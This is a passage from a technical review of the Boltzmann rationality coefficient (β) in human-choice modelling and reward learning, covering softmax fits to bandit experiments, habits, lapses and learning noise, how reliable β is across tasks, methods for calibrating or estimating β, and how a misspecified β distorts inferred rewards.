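In the worked example, the estimate after one win is α, so the probability of choosing left on the second trial depends only on the product αβ, and halving α while doubling β leaves it unchanged. By the third trial the estimate is α(1 − α), and the two parameters start to have different effects, but the difference is tiny when α is small. Someone with α = 0.1 and β = 10 would choose left on that trial 71.1% of the time, compared with 72.1% for someone with α = 0.05 and β = 20. It would take about 8,000 repetitions of that trial to separate the two by two standard errors, even though one β is twice the other.

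Longer sequences help because a slow learner also takes longer to forget. But the trade-off can still create a false correlation across people between low learning rates and more precise choices. Wilson and Collins suggest simulating people whose α and β are unrelated and checking whether the fitted values are correlated. If they are, a similar correlation in real data may come from the fitting procedure.

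### Softmax against other choice rules

Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006), in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, asked 14 people to make 300 choices each among four slot machines. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 100 points, and each machine's average drifted over time, so people had to keep checking machines they had abandoned. The researchers compared three choice rules, each combined with a learning rule that also tracks uncertainty about each machine:

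- *ε-greedy*: pick the machine that seems best most of the time, and otherwise pick any of the others with equal probability.
- *Softmax*: the Boltzmann formula.
- *Softmax with an uncertainty bonus*: the same, with extra value for machines the person knows less about.

The scores below come from the study's *Supplementary Methods* (2006), with BIC converted to the scale used above. The third column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model assigned to the 4,161 recorded choices. Random guessing would give 25%.

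| Rule | Parameters | Typical probability of the actual choice | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 19 | 36.5% | 8,540 |
| Softmax | 19 | 38.5% | 8,103 |
| Softmax with bonus | 20 | 38.5% | 8,111 |

Softmax fits decisively better than ε-greedy by BIC, with the same number of parameters. Since ε-greedy makes all mistakes equally likely, this is direct evidence that people make worse mistakes less often. But the improvement per choice is small, and neither of the alternatives to softmax was another rule that makes worse mistakes less likely, such as Thurstone's model with normal noise. The result therefore supports that general pattern more than it supports softmax's exponential form.

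The average fitted β was 0.112 per point, with a standard deviation of 0.055 across people. At the average β, a person was about three times as likely to choose one machine as another that seemed 10 points worse.

The fitted learning rule implies, oddly, that people thought the machines' average payoffs drifted about 18 times as fast as they really did. This puts the learning rate above 0.99 after the first trial, whereas the true drift would justify about 0.5 for a machine played on every trial. Perhaps people relied almost entirely on the last payoff, or perhaps something missing from the choice rule distorted the fitted learning rule.

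#### Mistakes or experiments?

In interviews afterwards, 11 of the 14 people said they had sometimes tried different machines to find out which was paying best. The softmax model classed 1,515 of the 4,161 choices as exploratory, meaning that the person picked a machine whose estimated value was not the highest. Many of these choices may have been deliberate. Ramachandran and Amir's method for learning rewards assumes that the demonstrator is not exploring, so it would misinterpret them. *Expecting the unexpected*, a 2023 review of how learning changes with age, concludes that β can represent either exploration or noise and that the two are sometimes hard to tell apart.

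The uncertainty bonus didn't account for this exploration. When all participants shared one value for the bonus, its fitted size was practically zero. When the researchers fitted each person separately, the bonus improved BIC for half of them, but it was negative for 8 of the 14, as if they were avoiding unfamiliar machines. *Supplementary Methods* suggests that the bonus reflected a tendency to repeat choices.

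Brain scans also complicate the softmax account. Daw and colleagues found more activity in the frontopolar cortex, a region associated with high-level control, during exploratory choices. They suggest that people switch between exploring and exploiting, whereas in softmax both kinds of choice come from the same random draw.

A different experiment does find deliberate information-seeking. In the Horizon Task, the computer dictates the first four plays of each game and then allows either one free choice or six. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, gave a version to 65 people. On the first free choice, people were more likely to pick the machine they had seen less often when they had six choices left than when they had one. They also chose more variably, picking the machine with the lower average payout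 more often even when they had seen both equally often. The same person's β therefore falls within minutes when exploring becomes more useful.

Noisy choice also appears outside slot machine games. Theories of optimal foraging give a fixed rule for when an animal should leave a patch of food that is running out, but real foragers vary a good deal in when they leave. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, attribute this variability to random choice in humans and rats.

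### What else can look like a low β

As with the drivers' unrecorded errands, an influence on choice that the model omits often ends up in β.

#### Habits and side preferences

Many people tend to repeat their last choice regardless of the reward it brought. Wilson and Collins model this with a *choice kernel*, a running record of how often the person has recently picked each option, and add a multiple of it to βQ(c) in the softmax exponent.

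Suppose someone's β is 4, one machine is worth 0.5 more to her than the other, and repeating her last choice adds 1.5 to the exponent. If she last picked the better machine, she picks it again 97% of the time, and if she last picked the worse one, she switches to the better one 62% of the time. If payoffs change so often that her last choice is now the worse machine half the time, she chooses the better one 80% of the time overall, and a model that ignores the habit would estimate β at 2.7. If the same machine stays better for a long time, her habit mostly repeats good choices, so she picks the better machine 96% of the time and the estimate rises to 6.1.

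A preference for one side of the screen causes a similar problem when the better machine is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. In Wilson and Collins's simulations, leaving this preference out of the model made the estimates of both α and β much less accurate, and including it largely restored their accuracy.

#### Lapses

A lapse term, like the random answers in the labeller model that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, mixes softmax with random choice:

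P(c) = (1 − ε) × softmax probability + ε/K

where ε is the lapse rate and K is the number of options. Omitting lapses affects careful people most. With a value gap of 0.6 and a lapse rate of 5%, a person whose true β is 10 appears to have a β of 6, while a person whose true β is 2 appears to have 1.9. Two people who lapse equally often therefore look more alike than they are.

#### Noise in learning

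A person may choose perfectly according to her estimates but update them imprecisely. The learning rule then becomes

Q(c) ← Q(c) + α(r − Q(c)) + noise

Learning noise affects choices for longer than choice noise, which is drawn anew on every trial. If a player underestimates a slot machine's value by 0.2 and her learning rate α is 0.5, playing it once more halves the error, but the error stays if she avoids the machine because it seems bad. Her mistakes should therefore come in runs. A model without learning noise attributes each mistake to choice noise, so fitting it gives a lower estimate of β.

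Neuroscientists fitted models with noisy learning, checked them against brain activity and pupil size, and traced most non-greedy choices to noise in the learning. *Noise in Cognition* (2025) describes a similar result from an experiment in which people combined several cues to predict the weather. Noise added after each cue explained almost all departures from ideal performance, although systematic errors in the calculation might produce the same pattern.

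Learning noise and choice noise can also change in opposite directions. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (2023) fitted both. In one of its three conditions, people chose more variably than in the other two but learned more precisely. Fitting only β would combine the two changes into one number.

A β fitted to a slot machine task may partly reflect noise from having to remember what each machine paid. A labeller comparing two chatbot answers has both in front of her, so that part of the noise may not apply when the same β is used to model her choices.

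### How random is the randomness?

If β absorbs whatever the model leaves out, a complete model might leave no randomness. Wang and Wilson tested this by secretly repeating games, so that people faced the same choice after the same payoffs twice, several minutes apart. If something in the game determined their choices, they would choose the same way both times. If the noise were purely random, someone who picks the worse machine 30% of the time would choose differently in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the pairs.

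People were less consistent than the first account predicts and more consistent than the second. Wang and Wilson fitted a model with both components and estimate that at least 14% of the variability was a fixed response to what people had seen, leaving up to 86% random. The random share could be smaller because a passing mood or a lapse of attention would also differ between repetitions. Both components grew in proportion when people had more choices left.

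Other researchers have looked for structure that the classical models miss by using neural networks, which learn a model of behaviour from data instead of starting from a hand-written rule. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025) used networks of just one to four units, which predicted individual behaviour better than the classical models across six reward-learning tasks and eight datasets from animals and humans. The networks are small enough to inspect, and inspecting them revealed patterns absent from the standard model, including learning rates that depend on the current state and rewards that make the subject more indifferent between options.

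Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, applied neural networks to nearly 1.3 million trials of the Horizon Task from 1,392 people. The networks fitted better overall than the traditional model, but people's choices remained harder to predict when they had more choices left to make. Luo and colleagues conclude that random exploration is substantially random. A network's failure to find a pattern can't prove that none exists, but the repeated games support the same conclusion and don't depend on what a network can learn.

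These results challenge the assumption that the score in the softmax is β times a simple running average of past rewards. Neural networks predict choices better, which shows that this score leaves out habits and kinds of learning that affect what people choose. The softmax itself remains mainly as a way of writing probabilities. Any positive probabilities can take that form, and neural networks that predict choices normally end with a softmax too.

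### How far β belongs to the person

A measure of a stable trait should give similar results when the same person repeats a task. Researchers often check this with an intraclass correlation, which is near 1 if the differences between people persist and near 0 if they don't. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* (2025) retested people after six weeks. The reliability of value-guided exploration, which is how strongly estimated values influence choices, was 0.47 in two slot machine tasks but only 0.11 in the Horizon Task.

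Some studies instead fit a *reward sensitivity*, which multiplies each payoff before learning. This parameter is equivalent to β if the estimates start at zero and the model has only one sensitivity. In *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* (2023), the reliability of reward sensitivity over many short sessions was 0.34. Sensitivity also changes with practice. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (2025) found that average sensitivity to reward and punishment almost tripled between the first session and a second one three days later, then levelled off.

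In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* (2026), Pike, Board and colleagues gave five tasks to 548 people and retested 115 of them two weeks later. Reliability averaged 0.43 across all the fitted parameters, and rose to 0.64 when they fitted both sessions in one model that allows for estimation error. The higher figure suggests that the underlying traits are fairly stable, but anyone who needs β for a particular person still has to use the noisier estimate.

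Coefficients from different tasks were much less closely related. The highest correlation between β-type coefficients was 0.23, or 0.35 after allowing for estimation error, between a four-option slot machine task and a version of the exploration task. Even at 0.35, one coefficient accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other.

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) compared three learning tasks in 291 people aged 8 to 30. In the first, people learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, with misleading feedback 30% of the time. In the second, they looked for a coin in one of two boxes, and the correct box changed without warning. In the third, they had to remember the correct button for each of up to five pictures. The model for this third task used a lapse-like noise term in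 place of β.

The average fitted temperature, 1/β, was 0.095 for the butterflies and 0.33 for the boxes. If a reward counts as 1 in both tasks and one option seems 0.5 better than the other, a person with the average temperature picks the better option 99.5% of the time in the first task and 82% in the second. For every parameter compared, values differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task. The fitted values also followed the demands of each task, with noisier choices in the box task, where the changing boxes made exploration useful.

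People's noise levels relative to each other were more consistent across tasks. Those who chose more noisily in the butterfly task also tended to do so in each of the other two, even after controlling for age. But noise in the box task didn't predict noise in the picture task, and these two tasks had the least in common. To find out how much agreement was possible, Eckstein and colleagues simulated people who each kept the same parameters in every task, and fitted their choices in the same way. Real people's noise parameters agreed as closely as the simulated ones only between the butterfly and picture tasks. In all three tasks, noise fell from childhood and levelled off towards adulthood.

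A β from one of these experiments is therefore reasonable evidence that one person will choose more noisily than another in a similar task, but poor evidence for the value of β to use in other tasks. A learner that applied the average temperature from the butterfly task to the box task would predict about one mistake in 200 choices at a gap of 0.5, while the model fitted to the box task predicts nearly one in five.

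## Setting and estimating the coefficient in reward learning

β varies too much between tasks for someone training a reward model to take the right value from a psychology paper. They can leave β at 1, choose another number, measure it, or infer it along with the reward. The more elaborate methods need more data, stronger assumptions, or both.

### Leaving β at 1

Many papers omit β from the formula, which sets it to 1. Ghosal and colleagues cite guided cost learning and Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on learning from comparisons as examples.

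Fixing β at 1 loses no generality if the reward can take any scale and all the choices come from one source, because only the product of β and the reward affects the choices. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) learn a reward from an expert in one environment and use it to train a policy in another. They explicitly set the expert's temperature to 1 and measure rewards in units of that temperature, so the temperature in the second environment is relative to the expert's.

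Setting β = 1 becomes an assumption about people once something else limits the size of the reward. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, for example, the model predicts that a labeller picks the better of two answers at most 73% of the time, so it can't fit someone who does so 95% of the time. Setting β = 1 is also an assumption when a learner pools data from different people or kinds of feedback, since it treats them all as equally noisy.

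Simulated experiments can hide the problem, because the researcher may generate the labels with the same β that the learner assumes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a temperature of 1 for its simulated labeller, but also tests higher ones. If the labeller gets a pair right 90% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers that to 75%.

### Choosing one value

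Other researchers set the coefficient by hand. Ghosal and colleagues cite Ramachandran and Amir, as well as Jeon and colleagues, as examples, and describe the chosen values as often heuristic. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which presents an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, suggests that measured coefficients could guide such choices in future or serve as priors.

One way to choose β is to guess how much reward people lose on average through mistakes. Jeon and colleagues show that each average loss corresponds to one value of β. If two answers differ by 1 in reward and a labeller loses 0.1 on average, she picks the worse one 10% of the time, which gives β = ln 9, or about 2.2.

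The coefficient can be estimated from how often labellers agree, rather than guessed. Suppose two labellers share a reward, choose independently and agree 73% of the time, as in the summarisation project mentioned at the start. If every comparison is equally hard, each labeller picks the better option 84% of the time, so β times the reward gap is about 1.65. If some of the disagreement comes from different tastes, 1.65 is too low.

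A value of β that suits comparisons may be wrong for demonstrations. At β = 2.2, a person choosing between two routes picks the better one 90% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the other. If there are ten inferior routes, each worth 1 less than the best, she picks the best one only 47% of the time under the same formula. Keeping the rate at 90% would require a β of 4.5.

A less subjective method is to try several values of the coefficient and keep the one that best predicts choices not used in training. Suppose the learner has already chosen the "speed" reward for the commuter and tests each value on the ten evenings when she took the motorway nine times and the riverside road once.

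| β | Typical probability given to her actual choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 1.72 | 59% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 10 | 14% |

If the table listed more values of β, its right-hand column would peak at β = 1.72, but ten evenings are too few to reliably distinguish a β of 1 from a β of 3. They are enough to rule out 10, which is useful because a single mistake is so damaging when β is very high. The test works only because the reward's scale is fixed. If the learner can rescale the reward freely when refitting it for each β, every value of β predicts the choices equally well.

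### Calibrating on a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues measure β by making the reward known:

1. Choose a calibration reward and explain it to the person, for example how many points each colour of square is worth on a grid.
2. Ask her for feedback that serves this reward, such as comparisons or demonstrations.
3. For each possible β, compute the probability of the feedback she gave.
4. Keep the β that makes this probability highest.
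5. Use that β when inferring the reward she really has.

For a choice from a list, the best-fitting β is the one at which the model earns the same average reward as she did. Suppose she answers 100 questions, each with one option worth 1 and another worth 0, and picks the better option 73 times. Her average is 0.73, so β must satisfy

1 / (1 + exp(−β)) = 0.73

which gives β = ln(73/27) = 0.99.

We can calculate how far chance could have moved this estimate from the *Fisher information*, which measures how much an answer reveals about an unknown quantity. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the formula for comparisons. If the reward gap is g and she picks the better option with probability p, each answer contributes g²p(1 − p) to the information about β. The standard error is one over the square root of the total information. Here the total is 100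 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 19.7, so the standard error is 0.23 and a 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.44. With only 20 answers, the standard error would be 0.5 and the interval would run from about 0 to 2. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 500 answers.

The precision of the estimate also depends on the reward gap between the two options. Choices reveal little about β when the gap is so small that people are nearly guessing, or so large that they almost never make a mistake. For someone with β = 1, the most informative gap is 2.4, at which she picks the better option 92% of the time. Twenty questions with this gap give a standard error of 0.34, compared with 0.5 for a gap of 1. But there is an 18% chance that she gets all 20 right, and the best-fitting β is then infinite. A short calibration therefore needs a mixture of gaps or a prior that keeps β finite.

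In their simulations, Ghosal and colleagues used four calibration rewards and asked for feedback five times for each. They then tried the method on seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards. To infer each reward, the learner used a β fitted to the other four, so it had 20 responses of each type. Twenty comparisons is a small sample for estimating β, though a demonstration can reveal more than a comparison because it contains many actions. The fitted β helped mainly with demonstrations, which the researchers had deliberately made difficult by using slippery controls.

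#### Can people want what they are told to want?

Calibration assumes that the person adopts the stated reward. Ghosal and colleagues admit that they rely on being able to "incept" a reward into someone's head. They cite a driving simulator where this kind of calibration worked well, but expect it to be difficult in other settings. Kaufmann and colleagues consider such calibration infeasible for most tasks.

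The assumption that a person pursues the goal she is given is easiest to believe when the goal is simple and somebody can score the result. A player can try to reach blue squares without caring about blue, and paying her for each point gives her a reason of her own to try. An engineer could also ask a labeller to pick the chatbot answer with fewer factual errors, and check her choices against a list of the errors. But that would measure how well she spots errors, and her mistakes may have different causes when she later picks the answer she finds more helpful. For example, she may judge a long answer by its first paragraph.

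A low estimate of β can mean either that the person chooses carelessly or that she doesn't care much about the exercise, as is also true of a β measured per pound.

Even a person who fully adopts each reward may not have the same β for all of them. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases and fitted β separately for many rewards. For short-sighted people, who give later rewards too little weight, the fitted values were nearly the same across rewards. The values varied more for people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about chance events, so a β measured on one reward predicted the β for another less accurately.

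### Inferring β and the reward together

If nobody can supply a known reward, the learner can treat β as another unknown. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did this in 2011 with a prior over rewards and a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values, as the prior for β. Their simplest sampler works as follows:

1. Draw a reward function and a β from their priors.
2. Compute the Q-values for that reward, and from them the Boltzmann probability of every action.
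3. Multiply the probabilities of the actions the person took.
4. Move to the new pair with probability equal to this product divided by the product for the current pair, or always if the ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise stay put.
5. Repeat many times, and treat the pairs visited as a sample from the joint posterior.

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) also puts a prior on β, in a model that covers several tasks. One advantage is that uncertainty about β carries over into uncertainty about the reward, whereas a learner with a fixed β ignores it. However, the sampler draws from the priors without using the data, so when there is a lot of data, few draws fit well and the sampler seldom moves.

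A more basic weakness is that the data determine only the product of β and reward, so estimates of each depend on the priors. Suppose the learner has watched the commuter choose between the motorway and the high street often enough to know that β times the reward gap is exactly 1. If the priors for β and the gap are both exponential distributions with a mean of 1, a special case of the gamma, the 90% interval for β runs from 0.35 to 2.9, and watching her make the same choice more times won't narrow it. If the prior for the gap had a mean of 10 instead, the estimate of β would be much smaller.

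To combine the inferred reward with a known toll, or to apply the same β to another kind of feedback, the learner needs a prior on β from outside the data, such as one from calibration experiments on similar people.

#### Unknown rationality in games

Virk and colleagues replace the prior with a normalisation. As described earlier, they require the vector of reward weights to have length 1. Their Blind Inverse Game Theory applies to two players with opposed interests who both follow the Boltzmann formula, each responding to how the other plays:

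1. Count how often each player takes each action.
2. Compare each action with a reference action. Under the formula, the logarithm of how many times more often a player takes it equals β times its advantage in expected payoff.
3. Write the payoffs as weighted sums of known features, which turns these comparisons into linear equations, and solve them by least squares. The solution is the weights multiplied by β.
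4. Take the length of this solution as β, and divide by it to get weights of length 1.

The first step needs plenty of data, because an action a player never takes has a frequency of zero, which has no logarithm. The theory assumes every action has at least some minimum probability. If this holds and the features vary enough, the errors in the weights and the temperature shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. If the features can't distinguish all the weights, the method returns a set of possible answers instead of one.

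Virk and colleagues tested the method on random games with ten actions per player, a true temperature of 2 and 10,000 observed plays. They compared it with an earlier method that has to assume a temperature.

| Method | Assumed temperature | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blind Inverse Game Theory | None | 0.12 |
| Earlier method | 1 | 0.50 |
| Earlier method | 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Earlier method | 4 | 1.04 |

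This result supports estimating the temperature less strongly than Virk and colleagues claim. The true weights have length 1, so assuming half the right temperature makes the learned weights half as long, an error of 0.5 from scale alone, and assuming twice the right temperature makes them twice as long, an error of 1. Nearly all of the earlier method's error is therefore in the scale, and the new method gets the scale right because the researchers gave it the correct length. The experiment does show that the new method uses that information well. A user who doesn't know the true length would learn the relative weights about equally well from either method.

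### Separate coefficients

A learner that uses a single β models an expert and a bored beginner as equally noisy. It can instead use a separate coefficient for each person, type of feedback or question, but then it has fewer answers for estimating each one.

#### One for each person

Suppose Anna and Ben share a reward, and on the same pair of answers Anna picks the better one 88% of the time and Ben 73%. Their log odds are 2 and 1, so Anna's β is twice Ben's. The reward gap between the answers could be 1, with β values of 2 and 1, or 4, with β values of 0.5 and 0.25. Adding labellers would give more ratios but would never fix the overall scale. The ratios are enough to decide whose answers to trust, and the crowdworker model described earlier uses them for this.

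Most labellers answer too few questions for a precise estimate of their coefficients. *Partial pooling* moves each person's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when the person has given fewer answers. If true coefficients vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a labeller's 20 answers suggest β = 2 with a standard error of 0.5, the pooled estimate is 1.26. *PEBS* (2026) applies the same idea to people who score answers from 0 to 100. It corrects for each rater's use of the scale rather than for the randomness of her choices, so its parameters aren't rationality coefficients, but they are also estimated from small samples.

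Liu and colleagues predict β from a person's background instead of estimating it separately for each person. They alternate between updating the reward with the coefficients fixed and updating the coefficients with the reward fixed. Each of these problems is convex, meaning that any local optimum is also a global one, but the joint problem may not be. Their convergence proof therefore assumes that the method starts close enough to the true values.

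Liu and colleagues fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a data set with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. To fix the scale, they set the weight on one item of each person's profile to 1. The fitted coefficient was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group, and 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models. Fluent English added only 0.009. They interpret these numbers as differences in rationality, but a high coefficient may mean only that the shared reward is closer to that group's taste.

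A researcher can also check how consistent people are without knowing any reward. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring annotators on whether they give the same answer later, under a different framing or in a different order, and giving unreliable annotators less weight in training. This is inexpensive and doesn't require anyone to adopt a stated reward, but an annotator who always picks the longer answer would score well.

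Lowering a labeller's β has a different effect from giving her answers less weight. Suppose three labellers in four prefer answer A to answer B. At β = 1, the best-fitting reward gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. Halving the weight on all their answers leaves the gap unchanged, but lowering everyone's β to 0.1 raises it to about 11, because people who choose so noisily would pick A this often only if it were much better.

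#### Whom to ask

When annotators have different coefficients, a learner can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. The 2026 statistical review describes methods that choose the comparison and the annotator together to learn the most from each answer. The most rational annotator isn't always the best choice because, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, a noisy annotator's mistakes reveal how close two options are, while a perfect annotator's answers reveal only which is better. The Fisher information measures this effect. The last column shows how many answers a learner needs to measure a reward gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.23.

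| Annotator's β | Picks the better answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 100 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 45 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 120 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 4,300 |

If the learner only needs to know which answer is better, one reply from an annotator who rarely errs is nearly conclusive. Noisier annotators have an advantage only when the learner needs to know how much better the answer is, and only if their mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula. If an annotator errs because she misread the question, the learner can't use her error rate to estimate the difference in reward between the answers.

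#### One for each topic or kind of feedback

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, point out that the reliability of feedback depends on the teacher and on how well she knows the relevant part of the task. They added this variation to an existing RLHF benchmark because the leading algorithms assumed that all evaluations came from the same distribution. In their model, as Kaufmann and colleagues describe it, β depends on the question and can differ between labellers. A programmer, for example, might have a high β for questions about code and a low one for questions about medicine.

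Kinds of feedback are easier to handle, since there are only a few. Ghosal and colleagues calibrate each separately. If the same person gives both comparisons and demonstrations, a learner can also estimate the ratio of the two coefficients without calibration, because the person's reward is the same in both cases. This assumes that the learner has the right choice set for the demonstrations. If that set includes routes the person never thought of, her choices will look worse than they were and the estimated demonstration coefficient will be too low.

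#### One for each comparison

Horter and colleagues set β separately for every comparison in the data. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice. The coefficient is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how abruptly it falls. They chose both by trying combinations on validation data for which they knew the right answers. On the larger of their two data sets, the values were θ = 0.4 and k = 30. A choice with D = 0.3 then gets β = 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets β = 0.05. With a curve this steep, the method comes close to deleting the labels that the judge distrusts.

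The judge uses both whether the question invites a bias and which answer the person chose, so someone who gets the Linda problem right keeps a high coefficient. On the smaller data set, the trained model reached 54.6% accuracy when the judge used the chosen answer, but only 9.4% when it used the question alone, which was no better than a fixed β.

In the main experiment, Horter and colleagues simulated labellers who often preferred the biased answer to questions designed to provoke 29 biases. They trained reward models on these labels, used them to tune a language model, and tested it on 2,900 new questions. Before tuning, the language model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time.

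| Biased labels for each correct one | Accuracy with β = 1 | Accuracy with β set per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did as badly as 1, because any constant positive β gives the biased answer the higher reward if three labels in four favour it. Setting β separately for each comparison can reverse this outcome. Early in training, a label's effect on the reward is proportional to its β, so one correct label with a β of 0.95 outweighs three biased labels with a β of 0.05 each.

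The gains were largest for the biases that the judge detected most accurately. After a correction based on 20 annotated examples of each bias, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. Compared with a fixed β, the tuned model improved by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most 1 point on the four where it was less than 55% accurate. On the smaller data set, tuning with the new method beat the untuned model by 8.3 points, but with only 21 test questions the difference wasn't statistically significant.

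These results show that a competent judge can protect a reward model from bad labels. They are weaker evidence about real annotators, because the researchers constructed the mistakes and each question had a right answer that the judge could recognise. The researchers tested only fixed and random coefficients as alternatives, so we don't know whether the human labels added anything to the judge's own opinion. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer. That risk is greater for questions of taste, where a judge can mistake an unusual preference for a bias.

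### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | When it is worth the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | Nothing | One source of choices, and a reward that can take any scale |
| One chosen value | An estimated error rate, or spare choices and a reward with a fixed scale | The reward has a limited range and the noise is similar throughout |
| Calibration | A goal people will adopt, and about 100 well-chosen answers for each coefficient | Games and robot tasks, especially when combining demonstrations with comparisons |
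| Joint inference | A prior for β, or a fixed size for the reward | The learner has to act on its uncertainty, and outside evidence supports the prior |
| One β per person or kind of feedback | A shared reward, and enough answers from each source | Some sources are much less reliable than others |
| One β per comparison | A judge that recognises the mistakes, and some questions with known answers | The biases are well understood and the questions have right answers |

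## What a wrong coefficient does to inferred rewards and policies

If β affects choices only through its product with reward, a learner with the wrong β should be able to compensate if it can rescale the reward freely. For example, a learner that assumes β = 10 for someone whose β is 1 would infer rewards a tenth of their true size, but would still rank that person's options correctly. Many learners can't rescale the reward freely, which is why Ghosal and colleagues could find that overestimating β can have "dire effects" on the inferred reward.

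### When the reward can absorb the error

Suppose a learner can consider rewards of any size and picks the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. The commuter took the motorway on nine evenings and the riverside road on one. With time saved as the only feature, the learner values the three roads at 3.44, 1.72 and 0 if it assumes β = 1, and at 0.344, 0.172 and 0 if it assumes β = 10. The two sets of values rank the roads in the same order and, with their respective β, give each road the same probability.

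Skalse and Abate prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong temperature still leaves the learner with a reward that ranks all policies correctly, if the person follows the Boltzmann formula and the learner knows her choice probabilities exactly.

The rescaling that Villin and colleagues describe also works when a learner carries the reward into new environments, where the same actions have different effects. Apart from errors due to limited data, the learner behaves there as the expert would. This counts as a loss in the paper only because the objective includes a bonus for randomness. Suppose two options are worth 1 and 0, the learner assumes β = 1, and the expert's β is 2. With this wrong β, the learner picks the better option 88% of the time, which earns more reward than the 73% that maximizes the objective.

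If the assumed β is too low, the learner must infer a larger reward to fit the same choices, and that reward may exceed the paper's preset limit on its size. Overestimating β doesn't cause this problem here, because it calls for a smaller reward, which the limit always allows.

Rescaling doesn't help when a learner pools sources that differ in noise, or when it weighs the reward against a toll or a KL penalty. A wrong coefficient can also affect comparisons between two fits. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) inferred how a language model valued positions in a grid world from its moves, with β fixed at 1. They fitted one set of values to moves the model made immediately and another to moves it made after reasoning. With reasoning, the value it lost by not taking the best action, given its estimated beliefs about where it was, fell from 0.467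 to 0.268. Because β was fixed, the scale of each set of values depends on how noisy the moves were, so the two losses are comparable only if the moves were equally noisy in both conditions. If reasoning made the moves less noisy, the second set of values is too large in scale and the real fall was larger.

### What a prior does

A Bayesian learner has a prior over the size of rewards, so it can't rescale them freely. Suppose its prior for the reward gap between answers A and B is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Choices depend on β times the gap, and the prior for that product has a standard deviation of β. If the learner assumes a low β, its prior therefore makes a strong preference for either answer very unlikely, while a high β allows for almost any strength of preference.

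The table shows how often the learner expects her to choose A in future, if it uses the single most probable gap.

| Choices so far | Assumed β = 0.1 | Assumed β = 1 | Assumed β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A once out of once | 50.1% | 60% | 97% |
| A 8 times out of 10 | 51% | 71% | 80% |
| A 800 times out of 1,000 | 71% | 80% | 80% |

The learner that assumes β = 10 draws a strong conclusion from one choice, while the one that assumes β = 0.1 has barely moved from its prior after ten. After a thousand choices, the data outweigh the prior at β = 1 and β = 10, and the learner that assumes β = 0.1 is catching up. A wrong β does less harm here as data accumulate.

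### Why overestimation is worse when rewards are fixed

More data can make the inference worse if the learner chooses from a fixed list of reward functions. Suppose the list has two, one in which the commuter wants speed and the roads are worth 2, 1 and 0, and one in which she has no preference. The next table gives the evidence from her ten evenings and from a hundred evenings in the same proportions.

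| Assumed β | After 10 evenings | After 100 evenings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Speed, 2.2 to 1 | Speed, 2,100 to 1 |
| 1 | Speed, 136 to 1 | Speed, about 10²¹ to 1 |
| 10 | No preference, 8,200 to 1 | No preference, about 10³⁹ to 1 |

If the learner in the bottom row could rescale rewards freely, it would shrink them to a small fraction of their size. The list contains no small nonzero rewards, so the learner picks the closest option, a reward of zero everywhere. It makes this mistake whenever the assumed β is above about 5.5.

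The size of the penalty for a single error explains the asymmetry. A person choosing between two options whose rewards differ by 1 picks the worse one with probability 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 10. Raising the assumed β from 1 to 10 makes one such mistake reduce the likelihood of her true reward by a further factor of nearly 6,000. Lowering β never produces such a penalty, because it doesn't make any choice nearly impossible.

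Ghosal and colleagues support the same advice, to err on the low side, with three propositions. One is that the probability of a mistake falls exponentially. Another is that if the person is perfectly rational, her true reward is a best-fitting reward whatever β the learner assumes, so underestimating β does no harm. This second proposition is false as stated. Suppose the learner assumes β = 1 and sees her choose the motorway once from three roads. That choice has probability 67% if the motorway is worth 2 and the other roads 1 and 0, but 79% if the other roads are both worth 0, so the second reward fits better even if the first is true. The proof goes from the fact that her choice beats the other options under the true reward to the claim that the true reward values her choice more than any other reward function does, which does not follow. The weaker claim that the true reward makes a perfectly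 rational person's choice at least as likely as each alternative is correct.

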